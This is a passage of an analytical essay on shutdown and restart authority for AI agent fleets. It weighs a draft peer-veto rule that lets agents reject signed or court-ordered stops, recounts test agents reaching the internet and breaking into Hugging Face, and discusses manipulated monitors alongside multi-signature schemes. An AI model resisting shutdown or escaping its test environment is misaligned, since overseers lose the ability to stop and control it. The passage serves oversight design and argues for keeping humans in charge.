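Under Aylward's peer veto, a fleet can reject a correctly signed order if more than 75 per cent of its agents vote to do so. The veto applies to agents in the two highest risk tiers, which include critical infrastructure. The agents vote over their own network, and each signs its vote with a protected key, so an outsider can't easily invent voters.

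The veto is meant to stop a hijacked authority from, say, shutting down a hospital's agents. But Aylward's threat model covers an authority that is "hacked or legally compelled", which, taken literally, means that agents could reject a court-ordered shutdown. He presumably has an oppressive government in mind, but he gives the agents no standard for deciding which court orders are legitimate.

The bigger danger is that the fleet may be the reason for the stop. If the parcel company's 253 agents had this power, they could block an order only if at least 190 of them rejected it. If each agent wrongly rejected a genuine order 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 25 would object on average and the order would stand. But as with ignored stop requests, identical agents may well make the same errors together, and an intruder's instruction or a shared flaw could make nearly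 all of them object. Four sensors in a reactor are better suited to voting, because each takes its own measurement and none has a task that a shutdown would interrupt.

The high threshold can also defeat the veto's purpose. An attacker who stole the authority's keys and hijacked 64 of the agents could force a malicious shutdown, because the remaining 189 votes would fall just short of 75 per cent.

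The veto is less dangerous than it sounds, because a fleet that rejects an order has to enter restricted mode. If the kernel enforces the restrictions, even a faulty fleet may do little harm while people investigate. But Aylward defines restricted mode in two ways. In his rules for working offline, agents in this mode may perform safe operations that the authority has approved in advance. In his list of shutdown modes, they may do nothing except communicate with the authority. Under the stricter definition, the veto would protect nobody, because the hospital's agents would stop working even if they won the vote.

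The fleet also has to alert a human review board. Aylward sets no time limit for the vote or the board's reply, and he doesn't say whether the board can enforce the shutdown if the agents object again. A veto that humans can't override would be hard to reconcile with his principle that critical decisions remain with people.

There are safer ways to protect the hospital. Aylward already requires signatures from several regions for a fleet-wide shutdown, so one stolen key isn't enough. The hospital could also require a second signature from its own staff before the enforcement points accept such an order. Agents could still object, but only by warning people who can cancel the stop. If nobody cancelled it within, say, two minutes, the stop would go ahead. This uses what the agents know without giving them the final decision. The hospital also needs staff who can take over the agents' essential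 work, because its agents will sometimes fail without anyone ordering them to stop.

### Why restarting may need stricter authority

A mistaken stop is usually visible within minutes and the company can often reverse it, but a mistaken restart brings back the original danger, perhaps before anyone understands it. For example, OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July after staff had fixed the weaknesses they knew about, but agents were back on the internet early the next day and broke into Hugging Face three days later. Keeping those tests closed until somebody had explained the earlier activity might well have prevented the attack. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

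Under Howlett's rule, only the same or a higher authority can lift a suspension or halt. This works reasonably well when people give the orders, but it is too weak if machines can give them. An AI monitor that suspended a worker could also let it resume, so anyone who manipulated the monitor could reverse the stop. A company that gives a monitor the power to stop workers should therefore withhold the power to let them resume. Howlett's rule for terminations is weaker still, because it leaves the restart to the operator.

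Aylward's restart token is stricter because only the authority can issue it, and the authority can impose conditions such as installing a software update or accepting closer monitoring. The parcel company could therefore stop its own agents at any time but would need outside permission to restart them.

If the company had to wait two days for a restart token after every false alarm, each false stop would cost the company much more, which raises C in the formula, and managers would hesitate to press the button. Aylward's rule could also leave healthy agents shut down. One of his automatic triggers shuts an agent down when it can't reach the authority, but the agent then needs a token from that authority to restart. His backup regions for unreachable authorities would help if they can issue restart tokens, but he doesn't specify in the draft whether they can.

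Rules for factory machines and nuclear reactors separate the two decisions in a more practical way. Under ISO 13850, someone has to reset the emergency stop by hand where it was activated, and the reset allows a restart but doesn't start the machine. US nuclear rules likewise require an operator to deliberately return the protection system to normal after a trip. Neither requires a regulator's permission after every stop.

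The parcel company could match the restart rule to the cause. After a false alarm in one worker, the duty engineer could check the evidence and restart it within minutes. After a stop of the whole fleet, the company could require approval from both the operations director and someone outside her department, with a written explanation of the fault and what has changed. If the fault is still unexplained but people need their medicines, the company could restart only the bookings for those parcels, keep payments blocked, and have an employee check each booking.

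## How can a system make sure that a human gave the order?

A rule that only humans may give the order works only if the enforcement points can verify that a human gave it. But a valid signature shows only that a person or a program used the right key.

Howlett's unadopted draft, which separates AI from the stop mechanism by class of credential, includes a worked example in which no person orders the termination. An anomaly detector detects that an agent is making too many transactions. A "governance module" then writes the stop command and signs it with the organisation's sub-authority key, and the agent's owner is told afterwards. Howlett puts the detector in a part of the system that agents can also use, so an agent may be able to influence the evidence. The detector could be a reasonable automatic trigger, but a receiver couldn't distinguish the module's order from one that an executive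 had carefully considered.

### Getting from a key to a person

The parcel company can start by giving the director a signing device, a small piece of hardware that creates the private key and never releases it. Her laptop sends the device an order, and the device returns a signature. Howlett requires protected hardware for all but the most short-lived keys, and any attempt to extract a key must leave an entry in the ledger. Such hardware makes the key very difficult to copy. But while the device is plugged in, an intruder who controls the laptop can send it orders, and the device will sign them.

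A physical button on the device solves that problem, because software can't press it. But the director still can't be sure what she is approving, because the laptop might show her an order for region 7 while sending the device an order for the whole company. The device therefore needs its own screen, which no agent can alter, and it should generate the text on that screen from the exact bytes it is about to sign. The screen can then reliably show "terminate, /org/parcel", but it can't show whether the stated reason is true.

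Someone else could also press the button. The director might lend the device to an assistant or leave it on her desk. A PIN or fingerprint reader makes this harder, but doesn't show that she acted freely.

Receivers also need to know which keys belong to such devices. Otherwise an intruder could create an ordinary key, label it "operations director" and sign orders with it. The company can use its root key to certify only keys from devices that staff have inspected. The root key should stay offline, because a program with access to it could register another program as a person. But certification happens once, so it can't show that the director still has the device a year later.

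Finally, the company should audit every use of a stop key. Howlett requires the issuer to sign the record of each stop, but a thief who has the issuer's key can sign the record too. Better evidence is something the key can't produce, such as a door log, or a phone call in which a colleague asks the director whether she gave the order. It also helps to compare the device's count of its signatures with the ledger. If the device has signed 14 times and the ledger contains 13 orders, there may be a signed order that nobody has used yet. Apart from that case, an audit mostly finds impostors after the agents have stopped.

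### Approving without checking

None of these safeguards can detect a director who presses the button whenever the AI monitor recommends a stop.

Aylward lists a related danger, "governance fatigue", in which someone floods the authorities with requests so that a harmful one slips through. His draft, also unadopted, addresses this for software updates to agents. Five AI "wardens" sort the proposed updates. The authority automatically approves those the wardens consider low-risk, and the rest need signatures from, for example, three of five human reviewers. The reviewers should have more time for each case, but AI systems choose which cases they see. The rules also conflict when the wardens split three to two, because three wardens are enough to classify an update as low-risk, but a single dissent sends it to the humans.

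The parcel company could make careless approval harder by requiring the director to enter a fact from outside the monitor's report, such as the number of payments the bank received from the suspect agents in the last ten minutes. It could also run drills in which the monitor recommends a stop that the evidence doesn't support, and end each drill before the device signs anything. If the director would have approved 15 of 20 such stops, her signature adds little to the monitor's recommendation.

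These measures still can't prove that the person giving the order made up her own mind. A human-only rule is easier to enforce if it requires evidence a system can check, for example that someone used a registered person's device, and that the device displayed the order and recorded a button press at a certain time.

### Requiring several signatures

A stolen device or a careless approval does less damage if an order needs a quorum, meaning signatures from k of n key holders. In the simplest version, the holders sign the same order, and each receiver stores all n public keys and counts the valid signatures. This shows whose keys signed the order, but the company must keep the list of keys up to date on all 24 receivers.

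A threshold signature avoids the list. The holders have shares of one private key, made by a method called Shamir secret sharing, and any k of them can together produce one ordinary signature. If the key is the number 7 and the quorum is two, the company draws a sloping line that starts at height 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. It gives holder 1 the value f(1) = 10, holder 2 the value f(2) = 13, and so on. Any two values determine the line and therefore the key, but one value fits lines with every possible starting height. A quorum of three uses a curve that only three points can determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

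Putting the shares together to sign an order would expose the whole key. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published as RFC 9591, specify a method that avoids this:

1. An organiser, which can be an ordinary program, chooses at least k holders. Each holder's device generates fresh secret numbers and sends the organiser public values calculated from them.
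2. The organiser sends the order and all the public values to the chosen holders. Each device uses its key share and secret numbers to calculate a share of the signature.
3. The organiser adds up the signature shares and checks the result against the group's public key.

The parcel company's receivers could check the result as they would any other signature of the same type, but they couldn't tell who had signed or whether three people had taken part. The shares of the key might all be on one server, and if a single party created and distributed them, it may have kept the whole key. A company that wants proof of human authorisation would probably do better with separate signatures from separate devices, though these take more administration.

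FROST can also cause delays in an emergency, because every holder the organiser has chosen must finish the procedure. A holder who starts and then refuses can block that attempt, though the organiser can try again without that person. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check the content of a message instead of signing whatever the organiser sends. Their document is informational and not an internet standard.

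Aylward requires signatures from several regional authorities for a fleet-wide shutdown. He doesn't specify how many, but his draft requires at least two regions for other high-risk approvals. His example of a fleet is every medium-risk agent in one region, so even a regional shutdown would need another region's agreement. This protects against one hijacked authority, but not against an AI that controls several. The regional authorities keep their keys in online hardware, and the draft doesn't require a person to approve each signature. It requires stronger evidence of human involvement for a risky agent update than for a fleet shutdown.

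### How many signatures are enough?

Suppose the parcel company has five key holders. It can reach each one in time with probability 0.8, and thieves obtain each key during a given year with probability 0.02, all independently. For a probability p, the chance that at least k of the five are reachable, or have had their keys stolen, is:

P(at least k) = Σ C(5, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(5−j), summed from j = k to 5

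C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of five.

| Signatures required | Chance that the company can give the order | Chance that thieves can give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.993 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.00008 |
| 4 | 0.737 | 0.0000008 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.000000003 |

Requiring two signatures instead of one is an easy choice, because it makes misuse 25 times less likely and hardly affects availability. Requiring a third makes misuse about 50 times less likely again, but the company then fails to reach a quorum in about one emergency out of 17 instead of one out of 149. If the company expects one emergency a year, the third signature is worth requiring only if a malicious stop would do more than about 14 times as much harm as a missed one. This slightly understates the third signature's value, since missing the deadline usually delays the stop rather than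 preventing it.

The independence assumption matters more than the exact numbers. The holders may all be asleep at the same hour, or the company may call them through a phone system that the fault has taken down. A 5 per cent chance that nobody is reachable lowers the chance of getting three signatures from 0.942 to 0.895, and limits even a one-signature rule to 0.95. Thefts may not be independent either. If all five devices are the same model, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that attackers find a flaw that opens them all, the chance of misuse with three signatures rises to about 0.0011, 14 times the figure in the table.

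Signers can also all make the same error of judgement. Three people who read the same AI-written summary and sign aren't making three independent checks, so at least one of them should look at a different source, such as the bank's records.

### Seven key holders and a pandemic

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names like example.org into network addresses. Computers can check that the answers are genuine by following a chain of signatures with the root key at the top. PTI, an affiliate of the internet coordination body ICANN, manages that key.

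PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to unlock the hardware that contains the signing key. They come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone. They insert their credentials one at a time, and enough of them must stay in the room while the hardware is active. Their credentials unlock a device that contains the whole key, whereas each holder in FROST has a share of the key.

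The policy gives every officer's card the same published PIN, 11223344, so the protection comes from the locked facility, the officers' safe-deposit keys and the presence of other people. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs of these key ceremonies.

This is unusually good evidence that people took part, but it is slow. PTI must be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice. The parcel company could sensibly copy the procedure for its offline root key, which it rarely needs, but the procedure is too slow for stopping agents that are making wrong payments.

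In 2020 the pandemic affected all the officers at once. The 41st ceremony was due in Virginia on 23 April. On 31 March, Davies (2020) reported for IANA in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some participants had withdrawn and others couldn't get flights. He was not highly confident of reaching the normal quorum. Only three of the seven officers for that site lived in the United States, so a domestic ceremony would have needed all three.

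ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) set out four options. The first was the normal ceremony, and the last was to stop signing the root zone, which carried a high risk of widespread outages. In the end, ICANN held the ceremony in California with minimal staff. Four outside representatives sent in their safe-deposit keys and watched online while staff acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*.

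PTI's staff thus had enough credentials to meet the three-of-seven rule with none of the outsiders in the room. An outside auditor and a live video stream were meant to make up for this. The next ceremony, in February 2021, again relied on local staff, seven of them, as Pavez (2020) had announced.

ICANN had good reasons for its fallback and consulted the officers, but a company that copies it has to consider that an attacker might cause the emergency. If the quorum drops from three to one whenever holders are unreachable, someone who has stolen one key can meet the quorum by cutting the other holders' phone lines.

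### Lost keys and unwilling holders

Emergency keys are rarely used, so one can go missing without anyone noticing. PTI has a separate group of seven people who each hold a share of a recovery key. Any five can restore the key together, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. The parcel company could run a similar check by having each key holder sign a harmless test message every month.

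If one of the five key holders is dismissed and leaves angrily with a working device, thieves need only two of the other four keys, and the chance of misuse under the three-signature rule rises from 0.00008 to 0.0023. The company also has only four people left to call, so its chance of getting three signatures falls to 0.82. If the system uses separate signatures, the company can remove the former employee's key from every receiver and add a successor's. With a threshold signature, it has to either issue new shares and make sure the holders destroy the old ones, or replace the key.

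Someone may also force holders to sign or to refuse. If an order needs signatures from k of n holders, it takes k holders to give the order and n − k + 1 to block it. When three of five must sign, it takes three holders to do either. When four of five must sign, two frightened or bribed holders can prevent any stop. Holders should live in different places and report to different managers, and each device could accept a second PIN that seems to work but secretly raises an alarm.

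### Signing orders in advance

The company could have three holders sign a stop order in advance and lock it in a safe, so that nobody has to find the holders in an emergency. ICANN's pandemic plan used a similar method. Its staff expected to make nine months of signatures in one ceremony instead of the usual three months' worth, store the later ones securely and release them on schedule.

Signing in advance works well for DNS because each signature covers a known future period, so one made for October is of little use in July. A stop order signed in advance has to remain valid for as long as it is stored, because nobody knows when it will be needed. Anyone who opens the safe where it is kept can issue the order alone, even if three people had to sign it. The long validity period also conflicts with the short deadlines that protect receivers against replayed orders.

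If the company does want an order signed in advance, the order should pause agents rather than terminate them, expire after a month, and need a new signature from one holder on the day it is used. The other two holders will have approved a stop without knowing the reason for it, so a strict human-only rule probably shouldn't count their approval as a decision to stop the agents.

### Fewer signatures for smaller stops

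The number of signatures required could depend on how much an order would stop, so that nobody has to wake three people to stop one worker. One signature could pause a region, two could terminate it or pause the whole fleet, and three could terminate the fleet. An engineer who sees a serious fault at night could then have region 7 paused within a minute while the company looks for the other key holders. However, someone who stole a single key could also pause a region.

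Howlett's draft requires authorisation from several parties only for the root authority key, so one use of a company's sub-authority key could halt every agent the company has. Aylward's draft requires more signatures to stop a fleet than to stop one agent, but its current wording would let an authority avoid the stricter rule by sending hundreds of commands that each stop one agent.

The parcel company could close this gap with an hourly limit like the one suggested for its AI monitor. Its 23 supervisors can't enforce the limit separately, because each one sees orders for only 11 agents. They would need a shared counter, or one checkpoint that approves all the smaller stops. Either could fail during an emergency, so full-quorum orders should bypass whichever one the company uses.

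### Who should hold a state's key?

Howlett does not settle who would hold a government's root authority key. For a legislature, he asks whether designated officers should manage a multi-signature key or individual members should hold shares. He also asks how, if members held shares, the system could count a supermajority without filling the ledger with signatures.

A threshold signature would solve the storage problem, because it is the same size however many people sign. But its threshold is fixed, and a chamber of 435 members that needs two thirds of those voting would need 290 votes when everyone votes and 267 when 400 do. The signature would also hide how each member voted. It would be simpler for the legislature to vote in the usual way and have several officers sign the result.

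Howlett also asks whether a court should have one key or each judge should have their own, with a majority required to sign. With one key, a clerk or a program could issue an order in the court's name, which is the same problem the operations director has with her device. Howlett expects any real system to start with keys for whole institutions and add keys for individual officials later, so the evidence that a human made the decision would be weakest at the beginning.

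*Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 proposal for the DNS root key, would have given several organisations a fragment of the key each. In the present system, a single operator runs the key but needs outsiders to unlock it. A state could likewise let one agency operate its key but require people from the courts and the legislature to unlock it, at least for orders as broad as halting a whole industry's agents.

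Howlett thinks it natural to assume that the executive would have the final authority to stop agents in its jurisdiction in an emergency. But his draft allows only the same or a higher authority to lift a halt. If a judge declared the halt unlawful, the agents' supervisors would still not restart them unless the court's key ranked above the executive's or belonged to a separate hierarchy that could overrule it.
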